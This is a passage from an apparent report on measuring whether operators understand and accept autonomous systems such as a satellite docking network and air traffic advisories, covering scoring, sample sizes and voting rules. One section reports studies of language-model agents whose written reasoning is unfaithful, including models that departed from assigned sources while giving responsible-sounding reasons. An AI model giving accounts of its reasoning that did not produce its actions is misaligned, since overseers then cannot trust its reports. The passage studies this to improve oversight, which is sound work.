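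Suppose the test has 40 new cases. In each one, the controller sees the opening of an approach and picks what the chaser will do next from four options: continue, hold its position, back away, or hand over control. Someone who guesses every time will get about ten right. To correct for this, assume that a controller knows K of the N answers and guesses the rest from m options. The expected number of right answers is then R = K + (N − K)/m, which gives

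K = (mR − N) / (m − 1).

A controller with 31 right answers therefore knows about (4 × 31 − 40) / 3 = 28 of them, or 70%.

A second controller reports full understanding, 7 out of 7, but gets only 13 of 40 right. The corrected score is (4 × 13 − 40) / 3 = 4 out of 40, or 10%. Random guessing would get 13 or more right about 18% of the time, so this result is little evidence of any understanding.

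The second controller may sincerely believe they understand the system. Suppose the chaser continues in nine out of ten ordinary approaches. A controller who always expects it to continue will rarely be surprised, and could conclude that they understand it. But if each of the four options is correct in ten of the test cases, answering "continue" every time earns only ten points. The controller's other three points come from cases of glare that they happen to recognise.

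If the programme had taken its 40 cases at random from ordinary shifts, someone with the same belief would have answered about 36 correctly, for a corrected score of 87%. The mix of cases therefore matters more than the correction for guessing. The correction is also reliable only if people either know an answer or guess blindly. A controller who can always rule out two options and guesses between the others will average 20 right, or 33% after correction, without being sure of any answer.

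Evidence is mixed on whether operators score higher when the system explains itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model, GPT-4, would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If guessing would have got half the answers right, correcting for it gives scores of 23% and 27%.

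Other experiments disagree on whether explanations make people more confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's prediction made people slightly more confident in their decisions but no more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports no effect on confidence or on how much people felt they relied on the AI. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which develops a questionnaire on how predictable a system seems, cites many studies in which explanations improved people's decisions. A programme that adds explanations to its interface should therefore run the prediction test with and without them.

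### Knowing when to take over

For safety, operators most need to know where the system fails. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people learn this. Its 160 participants saw colour pictures and an AI system's answers to questions about them, and half also saw the system's explanations. Without telling the participants, the researchers sometimes gave the system a black-and-white copy, choosing only pictures for which this made the answer wrong.

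The explanations did not help participants identify the fault, though they could have revealed it. When asked the season in one photograph, a system given only the black-and-white copy answered autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The explanations generally made the system seem more competent, whether or not it was working properly. The participants were members of the public judging small research models. Trained operators might do better, but they would also face less obvious faults.

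In a test, docking controllers could first list the conditions in which they would take over. The programme would compare each list with the failures its engineers had found. The controllers would then watch 20 recorded approaches, 10 of which end badly unless someone steps in, and press a button when they would take over. A press would count only if it left enough time to recover.

A controller who presses the button in every approach will catch all ten failures without understanding the system. A fairer score is the share of failures caught minus the share of sound approaches stopped. The controller who always presses gets 1 − 1 = 0, while one who catches eight failures and stops one of the ten sound approaches gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The programme should still report both shares, because missing a failure usually does more harm than taking over unnecessarily.

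The test needs both parts because people can know something and fail to use it. Three of the 20 pilots in the simulator study understood how the automatic throttle behaved during take-off but could not apply that knowledge to the aborted take-off. When the researchers switched off the signal that guides an aircraft's final descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the indication had disappeared.

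### The interface in the STARS programme

The Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS programme tried to design for this kind of understanding. According to *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft* (2024), its operators can't physically see what a satellite is doing, so they depend entirely on the interface.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a prototype in which the operator enters a preference, such as saving time or fuel. The screen shows several possible trajectories, each from a differently trained controller. The operator picks one or substitutes a manual plan. The team had hoped to let operators adjust the balance between goals during a mission, but the method for doing this was not mature enough.

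Operators have much more control over the safety filter. They can set each limit, such as the minimum distance from another spacecraft. They can also drag the limits into order of priority and switch some off. Help cards explain how the filter enforces each limit, and a timeline records the filter's interventions.

The trajectories should help operators predict the satellite's behaviour, and the limits show them what the filter will prevent. The timeline explains the filter's actions, which follow explicit rules, but not why the network proposed something unsafe.

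This flexibility could recreate the pilots' problem. If an operator could switch each of the eleven safety limits in the programme's paper on or off, there would be 2,048 combinations, before counting any changes to values or priorities. An operator taking over a shift has to know which combination is active, much as a pilot has to know the current mode. Help cards may also make people overestimate what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

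Hobbs and colleagues developed the interface with members of the US Space Force but had no results on how well people understood it. The design is promising but is not yet evidence that operators can explain, predict or safely interrupt the system.

### When an agent's own account is wrong

Agents built on language models can write out their reasoning in plain English, but that reasoning may be unfaithful, which is researchers' term for reasoning that isn't what produced the action. These agents seem easier to understand than a docking network, yet an operator could follow every step of the written reasoning, find it logical and still be wrong about what caused the action.

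One way to check whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning is to remove a step and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to 16 leading models. For most general-purpose models, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time, so the answers largely didn't depend on individual steps. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which had special training in reasoning, between 74% and 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore not inevitable, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which further training narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning.

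A model's reasoning can also sound responsible when the model is no longer doing the task it was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stay faithful to sources they had reason to oppose. In 65% of its reasoning on such sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful answer. A supervisor who saw that reasoning without the original instruction might approve of it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 was mostly faithful. These are older models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

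Most such experiments plant a cue and check whether the model reports using it, so they don't show how often the problem arises naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found varied cases without planted cues, including actions that nobody could have predicted from the reasoning. It also describes earlier work in which models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Each answer might come with a sensible argument, and an operator who read only one would have no reason to doubt it.

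The explanation test needs an answer key that doesn't come from the agent. Otherwise, operators would get credit for believing whatever the agent wrote. Suppose a purchasing agent writes that it chose a supplier for its fast delivery. If testers make that supplier's delivery slow and the agent still chooses it in 19 out of 20 runs, speed was probably not the reason, and an operator who repeated the agent's account should get no credit for it.

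### The case for limits over explanations

Some engineers would put much less effort into explanation and more into ensuring the system behaves reliably within known limits. For example, according to Hobbs and colleagues, the software on NASA's Curiosity rover checks the rover's condition eight times a second while it drives and stops it if there is a problem such as too much tilt. Operators can confidently let the rover drive without knowing why it chose a particular path around a rock.

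The STARS safety filter doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network either, because it applies the same limits to commands from a neural network, a conventional program or a person. The programme also worked with Stanford researchers to prove mathematically that a simple docking network would always dock from anywhere within a set region, and never at an unsafe speed. This is stronger evidence of safety than any explanation the network could generate, although Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs currently work only for small systems with fairly simple motion.

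This argument is largely right about explaining individual decisions. A controller with 30 seconds to prevent a collision needs to know that something is wrong and what to do about it. Investigators can work out the reasons later. Explanations that raise the controller's confidence without helping the controller predict what the system will do could slow the response.

But limits protect only against dangers that someone has listed, and only while they are switched on. A filter can stop a satellite from hitting its target but still let it inspect the wrong side. Operators also need to know where the limits are and what happens beyond them, so relying on limits makes the takeover test more important. For the docking network, a programme could reasonably make the prediction and takeover tests pass/fail and use the explanation test to find gaps in training. This approach would fall short of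 "traceable", and the programme should say so if it reports a TrRL.

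## How many operators must agree before acceptance can be called universal

Ratings and tests of understanding give a programme a verdict from each operator who took part. Taken literally, TrRL9 requires every member of the community to accept the system. In a large community, even a very popular system will probably miss that target, and testers can confirm that a system has met it only by asking almost everyone.

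### Why a popular system usually has a dissenter

Suppose that each of 100 operators accepts a system with probability 0.98, and that their verdicts are independent, meaning knowing one operator's verdict doesn't help predict another's. The chance that the first two both accept is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. Each further operator multiplies the chance by 0.98, so the chance that all 100 accept is 0.98^100, or about 13%. On average, two operators will reject the system.

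The table gives the chance that everyone accepts, for communities of different sizes.

| Operators | Each accepts with probability 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 40 | 45% | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 82% |

For a 95% chance that 100 operators all accept, each would have to accept with probability 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.9995, which is roughly one refusal in 1,950 verdicts. Few products are that popular, and random variation in a single rating can produce more refusals than that even when nobody really objects.

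Real operators' decisions are not independent, because operators train together, use the same displays and hear about the same failures. Suppose that each operator accepts nine systems in ten with probability 0.999, while the tenth has a flaw that reduces the probability to 0.809. The average is still 0.98. But the chance that all 100 operators accept a system is now about 0.9 × 0.999^100, or 81%, because most dissent is concentrated in the flawed systems, which have about 19 dissenters each on average.

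Shared opinions therefore make unanimity much easier to reach but weaker as evidence, because a hundred acceptances might all stem from one impressive demonstration or one respected colleague.

### What a unanimous sample can establish

Most organisations would rather ask some of their operators than all of them. Let d be the share of dissenters in a large community. An operator picked at random accepts with probability 1 − d, so the chance that n such operators all accept is (1 − d)^n. The larger d is, the less likely a unanimous sample becomes. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of d at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

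(1 − d)^n = 0.05, so d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Operators sampled, all accepting | Upper bound on the share of dissenters |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If 22% of the community were dissenters, a sample of twelve would still be unanimous one time in twenty. Twelve acceptances out of twelve are therefore compatible with around 40 dissenters in a community of 200. This figure is an upper bound rather than a best guess, and there may be no dissenters at all.

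The bound is approximately 3/n for n operators, which gives 5.1% for 59. Halving it takes about twice as many operators, and no number of operators brings it to zero.

The formula assumes that testers picked the operators at random and that each operator gave an honest, settled verdict. A sample of volunteers violates the first assumption, and so does a group of operators who helped design the system. Drawing names at random from the roster takes little effort, but those selected must take part, because letting reluctant operators decline would again leave a sample of volunteers.

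### Looking for one dissenter among 200

The risk of missing a dissenter can be calculated when the size of the community is known. If one of 200 operators dissents, a random sample of n operators includes that person with probability n/200, so a 95% chance of including them requires a sample of 190.

If there are two dissenters, the chance of missing both is (200 − n)/200 × (199 − n)/199. This falls below 5% when n reaches 155. The same method works for larger numbers of dissenters.

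| Dissenters among 200 operators | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 10 | 51 |

If one operator in twenty objects, a sample of 51 is quite likely to include at least one objector. To check that nobody objects, the programme might as well ask everyone. With forty docking controllers, it would have to interview 38 to have a 95% chance of finding a single dissenter, just two fewer than interviewing everyone.

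A census, in which the programme asks every operator, removes sampling error but leaves other errors. If a lone dissenter has an 80% chance of admitting to dissent, a census still has a 20% chance of missing that person. If only 180 of 200 operators reply and all accept, the other 20 could still be dissenters, so reporting "100% acceptance" would wrongly count them as having agreed.

### Sixty operators from six sites

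Operators at one site share managers, equipment and local procedures, so they tend to reach similar verdicts. Asking a tenth operator at that site adds less information than asking the first operator at a new site.

To see how much less, let each verdict have variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts from the same site. The total of m verdicts from a site has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, where the second term comes from the pairs. Independent verdicts would have variance mv. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by

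1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten operators at each of six sites and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 60 operators therefore provide about as much information as 60 / 2.8 ≈ 21 independent ones. If all 60 accept, putting 21 into the earlier formula gives an upper bound of about 13%, compared with 4.9% for 60 independent operators.

The 13% is approximate because the factor of 2.8 applies to averages and is not exact for a count with no dissenters. If dissent rates vary between sites according to a beta distribution (a standard choice for proportions), the bound is about 9%. If everyone at a site always thinks alike, the six sites amount to six operators and the bound is 39%.

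Adding operators at the same six sites helps little, because with a correlation of 0.2 they can never provide more information than 6 / 0.2 = 30 independent operators. Spreading the same 60 people over twenty sites, three at each, provides as much information as about 43 independent operators and reduces the bound to about 7%. A programme with a fixed budget should therefore visit more sites and ask fewer people at each. It also needs to estimate the correlation from numerical ratings or earlier trials, because unanimous verdicts have no variation from which to calculate it.

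### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The calculations so far assume that each operator has one settled opinion of the system. Operators' opinions of its individual decisions are much less settled, according to an experiment from MUFASA, a project within Europe's programme to modernise air traffic management. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes the experiment.

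The MUFASA team wanted to know whether controllers would accept a machine's advice more readily if it matched their own way of solving conflicts between aircraft. Earlier projects had tried to write software that reasoned like a controller, but none could guarantee a match. The team instead recorded controllers' solutions and played them back as if a machine had produced them.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, including three who were near the end of their training. In the first week, each worked through four two-minute traffic scenarios, in which two aircraft would come too close unless the controller changed a heading or speed. Each scenario appeared four times, rotated and with different names for its entry and exit points.

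The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into advice. In the fourth week, the controllers handled sixteen scenarios with an "automation advisory". Half its suggestions were the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half were a colleague's different but workable one. The controller had fifteen seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

Controllers rejected 25% of their own solutions and 43.4% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays.

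The totals behind the 25% are less certain. Westin reports 64 rejections out of 256, but eight replays for each of sixteen controllers would make 128. The project's web page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, lists 61 out of 256, or 23.8%. By either count, controllers rejected about a quarter of the replays of their own work.

If a controller accepts each of eight replays with probability 0.75, independently, the chance of accepting all eight is 0.75^8, or 10%. A perfect copy of the operator judging it would therefore usually fail a criterion that required operators to accept every decision.

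Some features of the experiment probably raised the rejection rate. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to find their own. The manual runs also came first, so controllers could have learned better solutions by the fourth week. Westin suggests that controllers may have remembered some of the replayed solutions as poor.

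Acceptance also depended on how busy the controllers were. They accepted 74.6% of all advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that people under time pressure may not fully evaluate what they accept. If so, a programme that tested only in heavy traffic would report higher acceptance from controllers who had evaluated the advice less thoroughly.

### Why they disagreed with themselves

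In a follow-up with fourteen Swedish participants, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined three possible explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Controllers might be prejudiced against advice from machines, the display might not have made the advice clear enough, or controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next.

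To test for prejudice, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The five accepted 19 of 20 suggestions. The one they rejected was a controller's own solution, labelled as automation. In questionnaires they leaned towards the human adviser, but their choices showed no such preference. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest prejudice. Two of the five also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so pressing "accept" does not always mean that a controller agrees.

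Nine trainees tried two displays, one of which gave much more information about which headings and speeds were safe. They accepted 72.2% of the suggestions with each display. Across both displays, they rejected 22.2% of the suggestions based on their own style and 33.3% of those based on someone else's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence for inconsistency is stronger. Westin went back to the conflicts that the Shannon controllers had solved by hand. A controller counted as consistent on a conflict if at least three of their four solutions to it followed the same pattern. Only two of the sixteen controllers were consistent on all four conflicts.

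The controllers' measured consistency depends heavily on the level of detail. In one conflict, ten of the sixteen were consistent about whether to move one aircraft or both, but only one was consistent in every choice down to the direction of the turn or speed change. In another, all sixteen consistently had the same aircraft pass ahead of the other. Controllers seem to have stable broad plans and improvise the details, so a replay could match a controller's usual plan and still include a turn that the controller would not choose today.

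Experts also disagree with each other, as Carvell and colleagues found among their instructors. A system that satisfies all of one expert's preferences will sometimes conflict with another's.

None of this makes the sixteen Shannon controllers dissenters. Rejecting suggestions is part of using a decision aid, so a controller can reject a quarter of them and still judge the aid fit to use. Operators should therefore give a verdict on the system for a stated task, not on each of its decisions. This distinction is harder to maintain when a system acts without operator approval. A docking controller who disagrees with the network's move has to override it or let it pass.

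To decide how much disagreement is normal, a programme can replay operators' own earlier decisions mixed with the system's, hide which is which, and compare the rejection rates. If operators reject 25% of their own decisions and 27% of the system's, the system's rate is little cause for concern. If they reject 60% of the system's, their inconsistency can't explain most of those rejections.

### Matching the advice to the controller

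Because the Shannon controllers preferred their own solutions, a system that learned each controller's style might win over some dissenters. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested this idea with machine learning in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32.

Each controller received three kinds of advice. One was based on the controller's own past solutions, another on the group's, and the third came from a program designed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, regardless of controllers' habits. The researchers tried all three on two conflicts in each country.

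| Country and conflict | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised advice rated above personal and group advice |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference between the three |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised advice rated above group advice |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group advice rated above optimised advice |

The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable, since personal advice was never clearly better than both alternatives. The test of personalisation was also weak. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a reliable personal model, so the researchers built the personal advice from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. But most controllers had varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how far apart they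 kept the pair.

A controller's preferred distance between aircraft was the most useful indicator of how they would respond to the optimised program's advice. Those whose preference was close to the program's target generally responded better. The researchers therefore suggest letting controllers adjust some settings, with distance as the leading candidate. This would be simpler than modelling a controller's whole style, and it might satisfy someone who objects only that the system brings aircraft too close together.

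But personalisation complicates a claim of universal acceptance. If forty controllers each accept the network with their own settings, they have accepted up to forty versions of it, and each version needs evidence that it performs safely. Westin also warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust independently of performance. A controller with a correct objection could therefore drop it because the system works in a familiar style.

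### Criteria that a programme can check

A programme can replace "universal" with a stated share at a stated confidence, such as "we are 95% confident that at least 90% of operators accept the system". The sample size then depends on how many dissenters the rule allows in the sample. The figures below assume that operators are picked independently and at random from a large community.

| Share of the community that must accept | No dissenter in the sample | At most one | At most two |
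|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 operators | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A good system will often fail a test that uses the smallest sample. If only 2% of operators are dissenters, the chance that 29 out of 29 accept is 0.98^29, or 56%. With 61 operators and two dissenters allowed, the same system passes 88% of the time. Both rules give the same protection against a system that 10% of operators reject, so the extra 32 operators mainly reduce the developer's risk that a good system fails by chance.

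The programme has to choose the sample size and the number of dissenters it will allow in advance. Suppose it asks 29 people, finds one dissenter, and then decides to ask 17 more under the 46-person rule. If 10% of the community are dissenters, allowing this second attempt raises the chance of a wrong pass from about 5% to 7%, and further attempts raise it more.

Another substitute is to require that every serious objection be resolved. An objection could count as serious if it describes a condition in which the system might cause harm or fail at its task. The developers would then have to fix the fault, exclude the condition from the release, or show that the problem doesn't occur. The voting rules would need to specify who decides that an objection is resolved and whether any operator has a veto.

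This criterion uses samples more efficiently, because only one person has to notice a problem. If 5% of operators know about a fault, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The chance that one of them reports it is lower. The rule can also miss operators who feel uneasy but can't explain why. It works best alongside a minimum share of operators who accept the system.

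At small sites, a census is usually the simplest choice, but a percentage threshold can then require unanimity. In a team of eight, "at least nine in ten" means all eight. If each operator independently accepts with probability 0.98, the probability that ten such teams all pass is 0.98^80, or about 20%. Allowing each team one dissenter, provided that any serious objection has been resolved, raises this to about 90%.

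Suppose a community of 200 has ten sites with eight operators each and two sites with 60 each. The programme could ask everyone at the small sites and a random 20 at each large one. If all 20 at a large site accept, the programme can be 95% confident that at least 54 of the 60 operators there do. This takes 120 interviews instead of 200. Because the programme judges each site separately, it also does not have to estimate the correlation between colleagues.

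### Sample sizes that regulators expect

Regulators have long had to decide how many users a test needs, though usually to measure performance rather than acceptance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects medical device makers to show that the intended users can operate the final design safely. Specialists call the test of the final design a summative test, to distinguish it from the small formative tests that designers run early on. Citeline's *Human Factors* put the FDA's minimum for a summative test at 15 people, based on the agency's 2009 advice.

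The agency issued a new version of its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. Research Collective, a consultancy, says it leaves the central framework intact.

Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. If an alarm would confuse one user in five, the chance that it confuses at least one of 15 is 1 − 0.8^15, or 96%. For a problem that affects one user in ten, the chance is 79%, and for one in a hundred it is 14%. If all 15 succeed, the failure rate among all users could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

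Test flying uses even smaller groups, such as the three to six pilots that the American fixed-wing handbook recommends. If six pilots chosen at random from a large community all accepted an aircraft, up to 39% of the community could still reject it.

These numbers suit their purposes, but an organisation that used one for an acceptance criterion could claim much less than universal acceptance. A 15-person trial is useful for finding common objections while there is still time to change the system. The programme can then test the revised version with a fresh sample of 61 operators, or with the whole roster if it is short.

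## Turning divided judgements into one verdict

A release decision needs a single verdict, but a trial with forty controllers produces forty separate judgements. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining them, and two reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts on the same ratings.

### What each rule lets through

Suppose the forty docking controllers work at three sites, with 20, 12 and 8 people. They rate the network from 1 to 10, and the programme counts 7 or more as acceptance. If 35 controllers give a 9 and five give a 3, the five dissenters might be spread across the sites (three at the largest and one at each of the others) or all work at the smallest. Another network might get a 10 from 19 controllers and a 6 from the other 21, in which case a majority does not accept it.

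| Rule | Scattered dissent | Dissent at one site | Lukewarm majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of at least 7.5 | Pass (8.25) | Pass (8.25) | Pass (7.9) |
| More than half accept | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| At least two-thirds accept | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Everyone accepts | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| More than half accept at every site | Pass | Fail | Fail |

An average score can pass a system that most operators reject, because high scores from some operators offset low scores from others. It can also fail a system that most operators accept. If 24 controllers give the network a 7 and 16 give it a 2, 60% accept it but the average is only 5.

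Counting votes avoids this but ignores how strongly people feel, so a simple majority lets 21 mild acceptances outweigh 19 firm refusals. A two-thirds rule requires 27 acceptances out of 40 and can still overrule 13 dissenters. A nine-in-ten rule lets any five dissenters block the network, and unanimity lets one person do so, even someone who may have misread the form.

Giving each site a veto protects people whose conditions differ from everyone else's, such as those at a station with older screens. It also makes a dissenter's influence depend heavily on where they work. Four dissenters at the eight-person site can block the network. But 17 dissenters can't block it if nine work at the largest site, five at the middle one and three at the smallest, because each site still has a majority in favour.

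Rules that make it easy to block a release also favour the current way of working. If the network is not released, the controllers go on docking by hand, which has its own accident rate. A veto is cautious only if the old method is at least as safe as the new one.

The remaining option is to have an accountable officer decide after hearing the objections. Unlike a voting rule, an officer can give one well-founded objection more weight than 39 acceptances, or release the system despite five objections that turned out to be groundless. But the result then depends on one person, who may be under pressure to meet a deadline. The officer should therefore answer each serious objection in writing, and should not be the person responsible for the schedule.

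The docking network could sensibly require a minimum level of acceptance at every site, which the officer can't waive, and then have the officer rule on any serious objections that remain. The minimum stops the officer from releasing a system that a whole site rejects, and the ruling lets the officer act on a fault that only one controller noticed.

### Majorities that don't add up

TrRL9 creates a further difficulty because it requires operators both to accept the system's performance and to understand it. Suppose three operators judge a system as follows.

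| Operator | Acceptable? | Understandable? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three operators find the system acceptable, and two find it understandable. Only operator A finds it both, so a majority also judges that it does not meet the criterion, which requires both. The majority's three answers are therefore inconsistent, even though each operator's answers are consistent.

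Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that work for any combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all the people alike, and settle every statement in the same way, using only people's judgements about that statement. No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgements on connected statements like these will be both complete and consistent.

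A programme therefore has to give something up, and usually it stops treating every statement alike. It can take a vote on each condition and infer the verdict from the results, which would pass the system above. Or it can count only the operators who judge that both conditions are met, in which case the system fails because only one of the three does.

TrRL9's wording supports the second method because it describes each operator. The lower levels describe the system, so a group could reasonably settle each condition separately. Operator B would rely on the system without being able to predict it, and operator C understands the system but rejects it. Neither meets the criterion, and combining B's acceptance with C's understanding does not produce an operator who does. The programme should count people who both accept the system and have passed the test of understanding.

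If a programme has only the separate totals, it can still work out the worst case. Let a be the share of operators who accept the system and u the share who understand it. The share who do both is at least

a + u − 1.

If 30 of 40 controllers accept the network and 30 understand it, as few as 20 might do both. To guarantee that 90% do both, the programme could require, for example, that 95% accept the network and 95% understand it.

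A threshold above two-thirds rules out contradictions. An operator can consistently hold at most two of these three statements: the system is acceptable, it is understandable, and it is not both. The three therefore can't each have the support of more than two-thirds of the group. However, such a threshold sometimes leaves the group without a verdict. In the example with 30, 30 and 20 controllers, three-quarters support each condition, but the group is evenly split on whether the network meets both.

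The paradox disappears under unanimity, because if everyone accepts the system and everyone understands it, everyone does both. This is an advantage of TrRL9's strict wording, and a programme that relaxes the wording has to deal with the paradox.

The problem gets worse as the number of conditions grows, and TrRL9 requires acceptance across several task conditions. Suppose the forty controllers vote on the network in ten conditions, and 36 accept it in each. If the four who reject it are different people each time, the network has 90% support in every condition, but no controller accepts it in all ten.

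### When a union or a chief signs for everyone

So far, we have calculated the community's verdict from its members' verdicts. Philosophers call this a summative account of group acceptance, in which a group accepts something when all or most of its members do.

Margaret Gilbert argued in *On Social Facts* (1989) that this misses how groups form views. In one of her examples, a poetry discussion group settles on an interpretation of a poem, which is then the group's interpretation even if the members privately read the poem differently. On her account, the group's view is a joint commitment. The members have openly shown that they are ready to treat the interpretation as accepted, and no member can cancel the commitment alone. If one later contradicts it without adding "personally", the others have grounds for complaint. Critics have replied that Gilbert was describing acceptance and not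 belief, but the release criterion is about acceptance.

Suppose a union signs an agreement to use the docking network, and 25 of the 40 controllers privately object. On the summative account, the community has not accepted the network. On Gilbert's account, it has, provided that the controllers had committed themselves to letting the union decide. If a site chief signs without that kind of authority, neither account counts the signature as the community's acceptance. If all 40 controllers come to like the network but never tell one another, only the summative account counts that as acceptance.

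The summative account is the better guide for a safety criterion, because a controller who distrusts the network can still override it after the union has signed. But a joint commitment is useful when operators have to rely on each other's cooperation, as they do with a shared landing order.

### The American controllers' veto

US air traffic controllers have had both kinds of power over new tools. In 2001 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General wrote that controllers "essentially have veto power". It based this on Article 48 of their 1998 labour agreement, which required the FAA to negotiate any change in technology, procedures or airspace that affected them. The FAA believed that the best way to get controllers to use its new tools was to sign agreements with their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), nationally and at each facility. By late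 2001 it had a national agreement for the conflict-warning tool URET but none for the Traffic Management Advisor.

A duty to negotiate is weaker than a veto, because negotiations can fail. In 2006, after the FAA and the union could not agree on a new contract, the FAA imposed its own work rules. The union could delay a tool and demand something in return, but probably could not block it permanently.

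Individual controllers had a more lasting power because they could ignore the tools. The auditors acknowledged that no agreement could guarantee controllers would follow a tool's advice. Even with a national agreement for URET, the controllers the auditors interviewed at Memphis and Indianapolis had mixed feelings about it. The FAA therefore needed the union's signature to introduce the tools smoothly, and the controllers' own acceptance to get much benefit from them.

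The current labour agreement, commonly known as the Slate Book, dates from 2016. It was due to expire in July 2022, but NATCA and the FAA extended it to July 2026. A June memorandum, NATCA and FAA (2026), amends its rules on transfers, and *Slate Book Extended Until 2029*, a thread on a controllers' forum, refers to a further extension. The systems the FAA has been buying in 2025 and 2026 therefore come under this agreement. The auditors' remark about a veto concerned the 1998 text, so it does not show how much power the union has over these purchases.

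The union also has influence earlier in the process. In May 2025, NATCA (2025) told members that a House committee had proposed an extra $12.5 billion for the FAA, all for priorities the union had identified. A union that helps choose the projects has less reason to resist the results. Some of the FAA's plans also barely affect controllers' own decisions. In its May 2026 hiring plan, for example, the FAA proposes AI tools that would improve routes before the day of departure.

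Support from the union's leaders does not establish that its members agree. NATCA's *A25-49 ADD NEW*, a proposed article for the union's constitution, would require a majority vote of the membership before the national board could ratify or extend a labour agreement. One user of the forum guessed that 11% of members would quit the union, and that others would stay because they thought membership helped with transfers. The guess is weak evidence about numbers, but people can belong to a group without endorsing what its leaders sign.

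A membership vote would bring the union's position closer to the summative account. It still would not show that controllers accept any particular tool, because they would be voting on pay, schedules and technology as a package. A programme that needs controllers to accept the docking network has to ask them about that network specifically.

### Learning from dissenters

A vote shows only that a dissenter said no, but the dissenter's reasons may be more valuable. The programme should record what they saw, in what conditions, and what they expect to go wrong.

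The next step is to separate faults from preferences. Operators can state a fault as a prediction, such as "the chaser will drift to the left when the sun is behind the target", which engineers can test by staging that approach. A simulator cannot confirm or refute a preference, such as wanting to keep docking by hand because it is the best part of the job. Preferences still matter because they affect whether people will use the system, but the remedy is more likely to be a change to the job than to the software.

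People don't always say which of the two they have. Controllers often told the FAA that the landing order from pFAST was "not the way controllers would do it". Meyer, who took great satisfaction in running a good arrival sequence, suspects that some of them were really afraid of losing that satisfaction. They might not have noticed this themselves. If they had, they would probably have kept quiet about it and criticised the software instead, because they would have expected managers to dismiss it as a reason to reject a useful tool.

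This is speculation about other people's motives, and it would be dangerous as a general rule because a manager could use it to explain away any complaint. The safe approach is to test every reported fault as if the report were sincere. If the fault appears, the motive is irrelevant. If it doesn't appear after a fair attempt, the programme can show the dissenter the results and ask, without threatening their job, what else would have to change.

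A correct objection can still be outweighed. Meyer describes a police officer who refused to "work with the darned thing" when an early traffic signal went up at his Seattle junction in 1924. Pittsburgh's traffic engineer thought that a competent officer was usually better than mechanical control at a single corner. But New York expected to have signals at 3,000 junctions by the end of 1928, at an initial cost of $1 million, whereas police officers would have cost $15 million. The objection about efficiency was probably right, but the savings outweighed it. Whoever overrules a dissenter for such a reason should record that the fault is real and that the organisation has decided to accept it.

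After any fix, the programme should ask everyone for a new verdict. If it asks only the dissenters, their number can fall but can't rise. Some who accepted the system may have misread the question or changed their minds after hearing about the fault.

### Staff surveys at an AI developer

The AI company Anthropic has also had to combine a few divided opinions into one verdict when judging its own models. It surveyed small groups of staff about whether a new model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. These surveys measured capability rather than acceptability, since a researcher could be happy to use a model all day and still think it unable to replace anyone. A "yes" was also the worrying answer, because a model that crossed this threshold would need further safeguards.

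| Model and date | Staff asked | Outlying answers | How Anthropic handled them |
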